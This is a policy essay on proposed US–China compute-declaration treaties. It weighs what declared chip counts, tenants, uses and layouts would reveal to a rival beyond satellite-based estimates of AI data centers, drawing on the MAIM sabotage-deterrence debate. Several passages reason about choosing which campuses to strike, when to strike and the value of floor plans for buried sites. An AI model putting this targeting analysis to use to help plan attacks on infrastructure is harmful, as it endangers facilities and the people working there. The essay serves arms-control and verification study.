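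Heim and Pilz's objection concerned tracking the spread of computing power, which is harder than choosing a target. An analyst doing that needs reasonably accurate chip totals for whole countries, and an error of a factor of two at each site could ruin the result. A rival looking for a country's biggest campuses can tolerate much larger errors, as long as it gets the order of the sites roughly right.

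It is less clear how far the success at Horinger would apply to a site whose owner was trying to mislead observers. Huawei put its cooling towers in plain view, and local officials celebrated the project. Scher and Thiergart were considering a government with something to hide, so the Horinger case doesn't refute them.

### Would equal declarations cost China more secrecy?

American campuses generate many public records. Companies apply for permits, negotiate tax reductions with counties and ask utilities for power. They also report to investors, and their executives boast on social media. Local opponents add to the public record, as they did in Memphis. State and local governments differ in what they publish, but an analyst could find most of this information from China.

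Chinese sites leave fewer documents of this kind, and FAS groups China with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries of low transparency. In July 2026, only three of the more than 60 sites in Epoch's catalogue were in China. This is partly because China has much less AI computing capacity than the United States. Epoch's customs-based estimates suggest that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. American export controls and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips also help keep the computing capacity of Chinese sites low. Epoch's largest American entry, Colossus 2, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger.

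The largest Chinese projects are not secret, however. In October, People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) included a drone photograph of a VNET data center in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia. The article also gave the whole region's computing capacity as 363,000 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second). If that figure refers to the 16-bit format, it equals the capacity of about 367,000 H100s. In August, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) named and pictured a campus that Envision owns in the same city. Envision described it as the largest of its kind in the world, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts.

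That description needs the same caution as Khazna's press releases. Cottier and Bye searched for AI data centers across China's main computing hubs and closely examined the leading candidates. They found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Envision's was not one of them. The claim that it is the largest probably depends on what Envision plans to install. Press leaks can be more specific. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the AI developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them to answer users' requests, not for training.

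The gap between the two countries is therefore widest outside the flagship projects. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which would put that total at around two million. Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents, would hold about 4 percent of it, and three sites of that size would hold about 12 percent. Most of China's AI chips must be in places that are smaller, less well studied or both.

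So an equal declaration would probably reveal more new locations in China than in the United States, at least compared with what the public knows. Listing smuggled chips would put China at a further disadvantage, because it would be admitting to large breaches of American export controls. If the declaration included serial numbers, as the MIRI draft requires where they are available, American officials could compare them with sales records and trace the dealers who sold the chips. China might refuse to declare these chips even if it did not fear an attack, unless the treaty forgave past breaches.

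China would not necessarily face the greater military risk. Its declaration would cover about a seventh as much computing capacity as the American one, if the customs estimates are right. The United States has more to lose from an attack, and it would confirm a target list that China can already largely assemble. How much secrecy each side gave up would also depend on the declaration threshold. If only campuses of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents had to be declared, both governments would mostly give addresses that the other already had, and Horinger would fall below the threshold by Epoch's central estimate. At the MIRI threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, China would disclose thousands of places that no outsider has listed.

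### What governments can see that researchers can't

How much China would lose by declaring its compute depends on what the American government already knows, which is secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to estimate China's total from outside and expresses the hope that Washington secretly has a credible estimate of its own.

A government presumably has access to every source that Epoch uses, and most of the obstacles researchers face are financial. FAS says recent high-resolution images, at hundreds to several thousand dollars each, are often too expensive for independent analysts. A large intelligence service can photograph a site whenever its satellites pass over and the weather allows, and can assign people who read the local language to search company filings and provincial news.

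Governments also have sources that researchers lack. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists infrared sensing, energy monitoring and customs records on the movement of important components as ways to find undeclared data centers. Governments can use satellites without a treaty, although an agreement could forbid the two sides to interfere with each other's satellites, as START did. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' statements and private documents can reveal a site. Intercepted messages and human informants may also reveal facts that no image could show.

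These methods also have limits. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring electricity use requires the utility's cooperation, which a rival government would rarely get. They also cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. That estimate is probably too low, because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. A modest AI site can be hard to distinguish among so many data centers, and better cameras would not necessarily help.

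We can reasonably assume that the United States and China each know where nearly all of the other's largest campuses are. A nonprofit has found many of them with purchased images, and a state that had taken the subject seriously for several years should have found more. The assumption is weaker for governments with few satellites or analysts of their own.

Even a declaration with no new addresses could help a rival interpret its satellite images. Epoch's researchers recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi because they already knew what an Amazon data center looked like in Indiana. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities, and a rival could do the reverse, using declarations to interpret images. If a verified register listed the contents of a hundred buildings that the rival had already photographed, the rival's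 analysts could learn which outward signs go with which contents and apply that to buildings not on the list.

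## What would declared chip counts add to outside estimates?

The MIRI draft would also require governments to declare the type and number of chips at each site. Without a declaration, a rival has to estimate the number, usually from the power a site can supply. A truthful count would be more accurate, but whether it would change the rival's choice of targets depends on how large the errors in the estimates are and how much the sites differ in size.

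### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation in three steps. The first uses the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch's researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that they could predict a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

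The cooling overhead is a number a little above 1, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The second step converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the most that one AI chip can draw by itself. The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead for the rest of the computing equipment in the building. For the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, the two overheads multiply to 1.74. The last step converts the chips into a common unit:

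H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ operations per second of an H100

Suppose an analyst estimates from a building's cooling that it has 100 megawatts of IT power, and believes it holds 1,200-watt chips. With the overheads, each chip needs 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts, so the building can power about 48,000 chips. If the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from 34,000 to 67,000.

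NVIDIA's data sheets support these inputs. For the chip in a GB200 rack, NVIDIA (2025) lists a maximum power of 1,200 watts and a top speed of 10 quadrillion operations per second in an 8-bit number format. That speed depends on sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. Epoch believes most developers of leading models train without it, so it halves the figure to 5 quadrillion. For the H100, NVIDIA lists up to 700 watts and 3.958 quadrillion operations per second, or 1.979 quadrillion after halving. The newer chip is therefore about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The 16-bit speeds, on which the MIRI draft bases its unit, give the same ratio.

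If the same building held H100s, its 100 megawatts would run about 72,000 of them. That estimate is based on Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which puts the Memphis site at 139 megawatts when it had the capacity of 100,000 H100s, or 1,390 watts for each chip and its share of everything else. Multiplying the H100's 700 watts by 1.74 would give 82,000 chips, but that overhead belongs to the newer system.

| Chips in a building with 100 MW of IT power | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents if power is wrong by a factor of 1.4 |
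|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 generation | 48,000 | 121,000 | 86,000 to 169,000 |
| H100 | 72,000 | 72,000 | 51,000 to 101,000 |

An analyst who knew a building's power exactly but guessed the wrong chip generation would misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of almost 1.7. The building with more chips has less capacity, so a declaration that gave chip counts without chip types could mislead the rival about which building mattered more.

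Epoch usually infers a site's chip type from its owner and opening date, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s, the chips in a GB200 rack. Even a published number can be ambiguous. A GB200 is properly a module containing two B200s, but Epoch finds that companies citing a number of GB200s usually mean single chips. A treaty would have to define what counts as one chip, or two honest declarations of the same hardware could differ by a factor of two.

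### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When Epoch could compare its cooling model's results with another figure, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. That range may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's actual capacity could be twice or half the model's prediction, depending on how the owner runs it, although Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice.

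The closest match is at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model predicted 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 megawatts. But this tests only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each of the three finished buildings at 79 megawatts of IT power, far less than seven such towers could cool, so an analyst who knew the cooling capacity exactly could still badly overestimate the computing equipment.

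At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building, including company reports and its own models of the cooling and chips. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* then lists 103 megawatts of IT power and about 50,000 GB200s for each building. The formula turns 103 megawatts into 49,000 chips, so the second step works well here. But the developer, Crusoe, had published figures for both power and chips, so a rival would hardly need the formula.

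The first phase of Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, looks like a better test because two groups of outside analysts made the same calculation. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers in August 2025, estimated about 200 megawatts of cooling and concluded that this was enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. Epoch counted 121 chillers in September and also estimated 200 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX later reported about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts in a filing for its stock market listing.

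The match is less impressive than it looks because the analysts may have already known the chip count. Hardiman reported in *XAI's second data center to come online within weeks* that xAI had announced, before the site opened, that it planned to use 110,000 chips. Epoch's formula alone would have given 96,000 chips for 200 megawatts, which is 13 percent too few but still a small error for someone choosing targets.

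The worst mistake Epoch describes came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar error at another site might have gone unnoticed if the figure looked plausible, and a declaration would correct it.

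Outside estimates can also correct an owner's claims. In January 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware) reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the site. A rival that believed the 1-gigawatt figure would have overestimated the site's capacity almost threefold. The rival could use the same method to catch a large exaggeration in a declaration, but not a small one.

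### When would better numbers change the rival's choice?

For a rival choosing the largest sites, an error matters if it puts two of them in the wrong order. To find the chance of that, we can treat the true capacity as log-normally distributed around each estimate. This means that the estimate is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. If 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28, or about 0.26. For two sites with independent errors, and estimates *A* and *B* of which *A* is larger:

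P(wrong order) = Φ( −ln(A/B) ÷ (√2 × 0.26) )

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. The chance depends only on the ratio of the two estimates. Epoch's factor of 1.4 covers errors in power but not in chip type, so the last column of the table is for a rival whose estimates are within a factor of 2 in 80 percent of cases.

| Larger estimate (H100-equivalents) | Smaller estimate | Chance of wrong order, factor 1.4 | Chance of wrong order, factor 2 |
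|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 3% | 18% |
| 300,000 | 200,000 | 14% | 30% |
| 300,000 | 280,000 | 43% | 46% |

With estimates of 300,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents, the rival has a 43 percent chance of choosing wrongly, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. But a wrong choice would still let it reach much of the capacity it wanted, because the site it attacks by mistake is usually also large. With the smaller error, learning the true capacities before choosing would raise the capacity it could expect to reach by about 35,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 percent. This is more than the difference of 20,000 between the estimates because the true capacities may be further apart. With estimates of 500,000 and 250,000, the expected gain is only about 1,600 H100-equivalents, or 0.3 percent.

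The calculation probably overstates the chance of ranking two sites in the wrong order when they share an owner and design. If the model overestimates one company's standard cooling tower by 20 percent, it will do so at every site that uses the tower, and the sites will stay in the same order.

The owners of some of the largest sites have already published what a declaration would contain. The SpaceX filing also gave figures for later phases of Colossus 2, which bring the total to at least 440,000 chips. Epoch used the cooling equipment and gas turbines to judge when those phases were ready. An Oracle executive told investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 megawatts, to its customer. A rival could combine such statements with images and learn almost as much about these two sites as it would from a register.

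Any ranking also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest known data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, and several sites have held first place in that time. At that rate, the record rises by about a third in the 90 days between renewals of the MIRI register, and more than triples in a year. If the two governments exchanged figures only once a year, recent images might soon be more useful to a rival than the last declaration.

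### Chip type and age

Two sites with the same power can have very different computing capacities, as Epoch's estimates show:

| Site or building | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha, first building (2024) | Google TPU | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 139 | 100,000 | 720 |
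| Amazon, New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha, third building (2026) | Google TPU | 79 | 111,000 | 1,410 |

The two Omaha buildings have the same owner and IT power, but the newer one has almost three times the computing capacity. The choice of chip also affects how the largest sites rank. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana first by power but third by computing capacity, behind Colossus 2 and Abilene.

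A rival can make these corrections itself if it knows who owns a site and when it opened. Amazon is known to use its own chips, and satellite images show when Google finished each building. A declaration would add more where such clues are weak, for example if an owner put new chips in an old building or bought chips from several suppliers.

That is more likely to be a problem in China, where some operators may have both Huawei chips and smuggled American ones. If the racks in use at Horinger held B200s, the same 170 megawatts would provide about 206,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch's estimate. Huawei is unlikely to fill its own campus with a competitor's chips, but a rival could be less sure about another company's site.

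The chip type would probably help an attacker choose targets more than anything else in a declared chip count. It could reveal frontier hardware at a site that looked ordinary judging by its power, or show that a large campus was full of old chips. Inspectors need the chip type too, because without it they could hardly check a treaty limit expressed in H100-equivalents.

### Empty halls

Cooling equipment shows how much computing a building could support, even if its racks are still empty. In late March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete from above. A month later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational there. Epoch took this to mean that only Buildings 1 and 2 were running, and estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 were running by late May. For about two months, a rival that counted finished buildings would have assumed the campus had twice its working capacity. One clue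 in the images was that fewer cars were parked beside the new buildings.

At Horinger, Epoch AI had to make a cruder correction. It multiplied each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the whole district. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings from the 286 megawatts suggested by their cooling to about 216. If the three buildings already operating were full, they would hold 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. With a declaration threshold of 100,000, that difference would determine whether China had to declare the campus.

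Measuring a site's heat or electricity use would only partly show how many chips are installed. Data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a low reading might mean empty racks or idle chips. A declaration that listed installed chips would show which.

A declared chip count would matter to an attacker mainly in the months after construction, when striking too early would destroy a building but few chips. Once a campus is full, the count would do little to help an attacker decide when to strike. Inspectors would still need it, because an owner could claim that a hall was full while the chips were somewhere else.

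### Stored chips

Chips in a warehouse draw no power and need no special cooling, so Epoch's method cannot detect them. If chips take about three months to go from sale to use, as Epoch assumes, roughly three months' worth of sales is always in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. A register of every chip would include these chips, and a rival could hardly count them any other way.

Stored chips do no computing, so a rival trying to stop a training run next week would have little reason to attack them. They would matter more to a rival that wanted to set a country's AI industry back for years, because the owner could use them to replace losses. Knowing the size and location of the reserve would help an attacker estimate how long repairs to an AI campus would take. But the owner can empty a warehouse in a few days, so that information would lose its value much faster than the address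 of a data center.

Stored chips are among the most important entries for verification, because a state could supply a secret computing site from uncounted stock. Inspectors also need far more precision than an attacker does. If a state declared 48,000 chips in a building and inspectors found 43,000, they would have to ask where the other 5,000 had gone. Outsiders could not have noticed the gap, because both numbers are well within their estimated range of 34,000 to 67,000, and an attacker would probably give the building the same priority either way.

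## Would a declaration show which buildings hold frontier hardware and who uses them?

Two buildings with 48,000 AI chips each can differ greatly in importance to a rival. One might be used to train a new model and the other to answer chatbot users' questions. To tell them apart, the rival would need to know which company uses the chips in each building and whether it uses them to train models or to serve customers. On a campus that also holds ordinary servers, the rival would first have to work out which buildings contain AI chips.

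Most proposed declarations would only partly show which buildings hold frontier hardware and who uses them. A chip register would identify the buildings if it listed AI chips by building, but not if it gave one address for a whole campus. Several proposals also cover use, in varying detail.

### Single-purpose and mixed campuses

All eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene are for AI chips. Crusoe has published the number of chips in each, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A declaration naming the buildings with frontier hardware there would give a rival no information it could use.

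Microsoft's Fairwater data center near Atlanta is similar. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes each Fairwater site as a single cluster of connected Blackwell chips, so probably none of the Atlanta buildings is full of ordinary servers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists four working buildings with a combined 769,000 H100-equivalents. Two more were under construction in May 2026, but Epoch did not know whether Microsoft would be the tenant. The data center company QTS built the campus and could lease new buildings to another company.

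It is much harder to tell which buildings hold AI servers on a mixed cloud campus. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company's Alistair Speirs says a traditional data center is designed for "millions of separate applications for multiple customers". A cloud company might fill some buildings on a campus with AI servers and use the rest for websites, email and business software. Cooling equipment sometimes shows which are which, as it did at Horinger. It helps less with Amazon's standard buildings, which Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover.

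A rival might therefore learn from a press release roughly how many AI chips a mixed campus holds without learning which buildings they are in. Like the attacker facing ten lookalike buildings in the earlier example, it would benefit greatly from a declaration that identified the buildings holding the chips. A treaty could hardly avoid giving inspectors this information, because they would have to know which buildings to enter.

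### Owners and tenants

Satellite images may not reveal who owns the chips in a building, let alone who rents them. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site can fail to show who uses its computing power and how much each user gets, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from cloud companies and the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret.

The largest campuses are partly an exception, because the companies have announced many of the deals. SpaceXAI in the table is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026.

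| Campus | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection AI |

All four campuses have, or probably have, a user that does not own the chips. A register that recorded only owners would list Oracle for Abilene and omit OpenAI. A rival with only that register would know less about who uses the site than someone who follows the news.

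It is harder to find out how the users of a shared site divide it. Microsoft has said that its Fairwater network supports OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team, its Copilot assistant and other AI work, but not in what proportions. SpaceX's stock market filing gives the number of chips in each cluster at Colossus 2, while Epoch AI lists the site's users but not how many chips each one uses. A declaration that showed which tenants use each cluster would fill that gap.

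Developers also reveal more about some deals than others. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* names Colossus 1 as a site the company would use in full. It also lists agreements for up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon, 5 gigawatts with Google and Broadcom, and $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity, but names no sites for them. A rival could see how much computing power Anthropic had arranged and from whom, but not where most of it would be.

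Outsiders are already trying to work out which developers use which data centers. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) includes a map of Anthropic's compute commitments, made to estimate the company's carbon emissions. An intelligence service could make a similar map for each leading developer, using non-public sources as well as public ones.

### Why training is hard to tell from serving

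Colossus 1 shows how little the outside of a building reveals about the work inside. xAI built it for training, and the company's *Our gigafactory* describes a single cluster with fast links between servers for distributed training. TweakTown's *Elon Musk* quotes a post in which Musk said that the site's 230,000 chips were training Grok, xAI's model, and that cloud providers were serving it.

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over the whole site within the month and use the added capacity for Claude's paying subscribers. The site's user changed, and apparently so did its main use. Yet in a satellite image from June 15, Epoch AI found no major changes since February except some new solar panels. Thermal images would probably not have helped either, since they show how much power a site uses but not what it uses the power for.

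The timing of a site's power use is a more promising clue to whether it is training or serving models. In a large training job, each chip works on a slice of the data, then shares its results with the others so they can all update the model together. Because the chips work and wait in step, the site's power draw can swing sharply. Customer requests arrive separately, so power use for serving should vary more smoothly. But a rival would need detailed electrical measurements to see this, and Microsoft is already smoothing the swings to protect the grid, which also weakens the clue. It runs extra work during lulls, has the chips limit their own power use and stores energy on site.

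The two labels also overlap. Developers now often follow a model's initial training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Producing those attempts takes much the same kind of computing as serving customers. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that the coding company Cursor did this kind of training on Colossus 2. An accurate declaration might therefore have to put one site under both labels. Epoch AI does not sort its catalogue of data centers by use, and says only that the sites may be used to run experiments, train models or deploy them.

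### How quickly a declared use goes out of date

A building full of AI chips will probably remain one for years, but its tenant can change within weeks. Suppose the American government had renewed its register on May 1, 2026, under the 90-day rule in the MIRI draft, and had listed xAI's successor as the user of Colossus 1. Epoch assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1. The next renewal would not have been due until July 30, so the entry would have been wrong for about two months, while a rival could have learned of the change from Anthropic's website.

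Other tenants could leave almost as fast. Measured AI reports that at least one of the Colossus agreements lets either side end it on 90 days' notice. Plans also change. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had intended to expand at Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Crusoe would instead build two AI buildings and a power plant with Microsoft, beside OpenAI's campus. A rival that assumed all ten of Crusoe's buildings there were for OpenAI would be wrong about two of them.

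The type of work can change even faster. Microsoft says it designed the Fairwater sites for "fungibility", meaning it can move different kinds of work among them to keep the chips busy. A dedicated fiber network connects the sites, and several of them can contribute to one training job. When they do, a declaration that named a single campus as the place where a model was being trained would be misleading even on the day the government signed it.

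This freedom has limits. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* explains that the steps most sensitive to delay, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the model, stay within one rack or site. Less urgent work can travel between sites. Older data centers may be harder to link to other sites. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites.

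Moving a whole job is simpler than splitting it, if another site has enough free chips. Musk said his company had moved its training to Colossus 2 before it leased out Colossus 1, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

An accurate declaration becomes less useful to an attacker as training runs finish or move. Suppose a rival wants to stop one run and knows it is at one of five campuses. If the rival picks a campus at random, it has a 20 percent chance of being right. An accurate declaration raises that to 100 percent on the day it arrives. Now suppose the run has a 10 percent chance each month of finishing or moving. The chance that the declared campus is still the right one falls to 0.9³, or 73 percent, after three months and to 0.9¹², or 28 percent, after a year, not much better than the 20 percent from guessing.

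The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, but the result suggests that a yearly exchange of information about use would be of little use to an attacker for most of the year. It wouldn't help inspectors much either, so they would want frequent updates, or notice before a large run begins, and those would be the most useful to an attacker too.

### Could the same knowledge protect data centers?

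Some strategists want rivals to know what each data center does so that they will leave most data centers alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that no great power would let another gain lasting dominance through AI. If one came close, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly interfering with training at first and by bombing data centers as a last resort. Each side would know this and hold back from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

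Hendrycks and colleagues argue that mutual threats of sabotage can remain stable only if states can distinguish threatening AI projects from acceptable ones. The threat of sabotage gives each state leverage to demand inspections of the other's sites, so neither has to rely on spies alone. Data centers that only run consumer services could then escape attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it was developing a dangerous new model, without revealing any code.

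The protection depends on the attacker's aims and means. As in the ten-building example, a rival able to reach every building might spare those it had no reason to attack. A rival that could reach only a few would still destroy just as many, but it could pick the ones that mattered most instead of relying partly on luck. A rival that wanted to damage the other country's economy might choose the sites serving customers.

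Jason Ross Arnold raised a more basic objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025). He doubted that the United States or China would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services accurately and in time. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Sabotage based on that mistake could start a needless conflict. Analysts might also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms don't show up in chip counts. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025.

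A declaration of use is meant to prevent the first of these mistakes. In Arnold's example, China could declare that the chips were for a cloud service, but American analysts would know that it had good reason to say so even if they were not. The declaration would reassure them only if inspectors could check the chips' use as well as their number, and could keep checking the use as the work changed. A register that listed the chips but not their use might even make the mistake more likely, since it would confirm that the stockpile existed without explaining what it was for.

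Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) that poor visibility does raise the odds of conflict, but that the visibility problem comes from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without their framework. They argue that governments will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them in any case. Verification would give governments better information, and the fear of sabotage would give them a reason to accept verification. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a dangerous breakthrough to take months or years to unfold, which would leave rivals time to respond.

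This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem. A government deciding whether to attack would probably make fewer mistakes with inspections than with spies alone. But that does not show that mistakes would become rare, which Arnold doubted. Under the clearest red line that Hendrycks and Khoja offer, it would be threatening for a huge fleet of AI systems to design the next generation of AI without human involvement. This line is harder to inspect for, because much of that work would be running finished models, just as serving customers is. Inspectors who confirmed that a campus was not training anything would still have to find out whether its models were answering customers or doing research for their owner.

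Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that even if a country develops AI in the open, its rivals may be unable to judge how dangerous the result is. They list more specialised infrastructure among the things states could agree on to make MAIM work, and it would also make declared uses easier to check. Microsoft is instead making its Fairwater sites flexible, to keep expensive chips busy. Wildeford and Delaney also describe a strategy of hiding the state of a country's AI work so that an enemy can't tell where or how to strike. A government that preferred this strategy would refuse to declare use at all.

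### Is function the largest gap?

For a rival that wants to stop a particular project, the most valuable information in a declaration would probably be what each visible campus is currently doing. The rival already knows where the largest campuses are and can estimate their capacity. In the earlier example of two sites that looked almost equal, accurate chip counts raised the capacity the rival could expect to reach by 11 percent. Learning which of five campuses holds a training run would multiply its chance of success by five, as long as the information was current.

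The gap is much smaller for other attackers. A rival that wants to destroy as many chips as possible doesn't need to know who rents them, although on a mixed campus it would still want to know which buildings hold them. States with good spies may also know much of this already. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", and a government that could read a developer's internal messages would learn where that developer was training its models sooner than it could from any declaration. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are much harder to penetrate than Western ones, so the United States might gain more from declarations of use than China would.

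Negotiators could limit what declarations reveal by requiring governments to declare the chips in each building but not how they are used. Inspectors would check use and report only whether each site had followed the rules. The MIRI draft rules this out for the United States and China, because its inspectorate must pass everything it receives to them.

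## When does knowledge of the internal layout matter?

Once a rival knows which building holds the newest chips, it may want to know where the computer halls are, how power and data reach them, and who controls the doors. None of the main proposals for compute declarations requires a floor plan. But inspectors who came to check a declaration would walk through the halls, so a treaty could still reveal a site's layout.

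### What outsiders can already see

Some of the layout is public, since most power and cooling equipment stands outside and some American permit files include blueprints. Because large companies reuse their designs, one set of plans may describe several buildings fairly well. Epoch AI also sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to identify the exact types of cooling and power equipment.

A blueprint in a permit file shows what the owner planned to build when it applied. The owner may have changed the plan since, and will seldom have told the local authority how it later arranged the racks and cables. Outsiders rarely find floor plans of finished halls, network diagrams, details of the power and cooling controls, or the routines of guards and staff. RAND found that such details were also scarce for other kinds of sites.

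### Ordinary and buried buildings

An ordinary data center has no special protection against weapons, and attacks in 2026 damaged data centers in the Gulf. A rival planning to destroy such a building from the air would gain little from a floor plan, because it could already see the building's size and most of the equipment around it.

The gain from a floor plan can't be larger than the chance that the attack would fail without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival expects a strike on an ordinary building to succeed nine times in ten. Perfect plans could raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points at most. If the rival expects an attack on a buried site to succeed only one time in ten, plans could add up to 90 points. Floor plans can therefore be much more valuable for attacking a buried site than for attacking an ordinary building.

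A weapons factory may depend on a few machines that are hard to replace, and an attacker would want to know where they are. An AI hall is mostly rows of similar racks, so a rival has less reason to care about the layout. The layout might matter more to a rival that wanted to limit the damage. For example, to interrupt a site's work for a few weeks without killing its staff, it would need to know where people worked and how the site's systems depended on one another.

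Knowledge of the internal layout matters more when the target is buried or reinforced. In June 2025, American bombers attacked Fordow, an Iranian nuclear site inside a mountain. Two officers of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) had studied the site for more than 15 years, tracking its excavation, its construction, and the equipment that went in and out, according to DTRA's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025).

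An owner's drawings of a buried site could save a rival much of this kind of work, or convince it that an attack would fail. The AI campuses discussed so far are all above ground. But if a government moved frontier hardware into a mountain or a reinforced basement, the number of underground floors and other details that hardly matter for an ordinary building could become some of the most sensitive items in its declaration.

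### How detailed can a declaration be without a floor plan?

The best precedent for a detailed site declaration is the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and access than its basic inspection agreement provides. Article 2.a.(iii) requires a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building on it, including the building's use and its contents if the description doesn't already make them obvious.

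Under the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), states should give each building's number of floors and approximate floor area, and label the building on a site map. The map should show the site's exact boundary and all its buildings, roads and railways. If possible, it should also give the coordinates of at least one point, so that the agency can match the buildings to satellite images. States report any changes every year.

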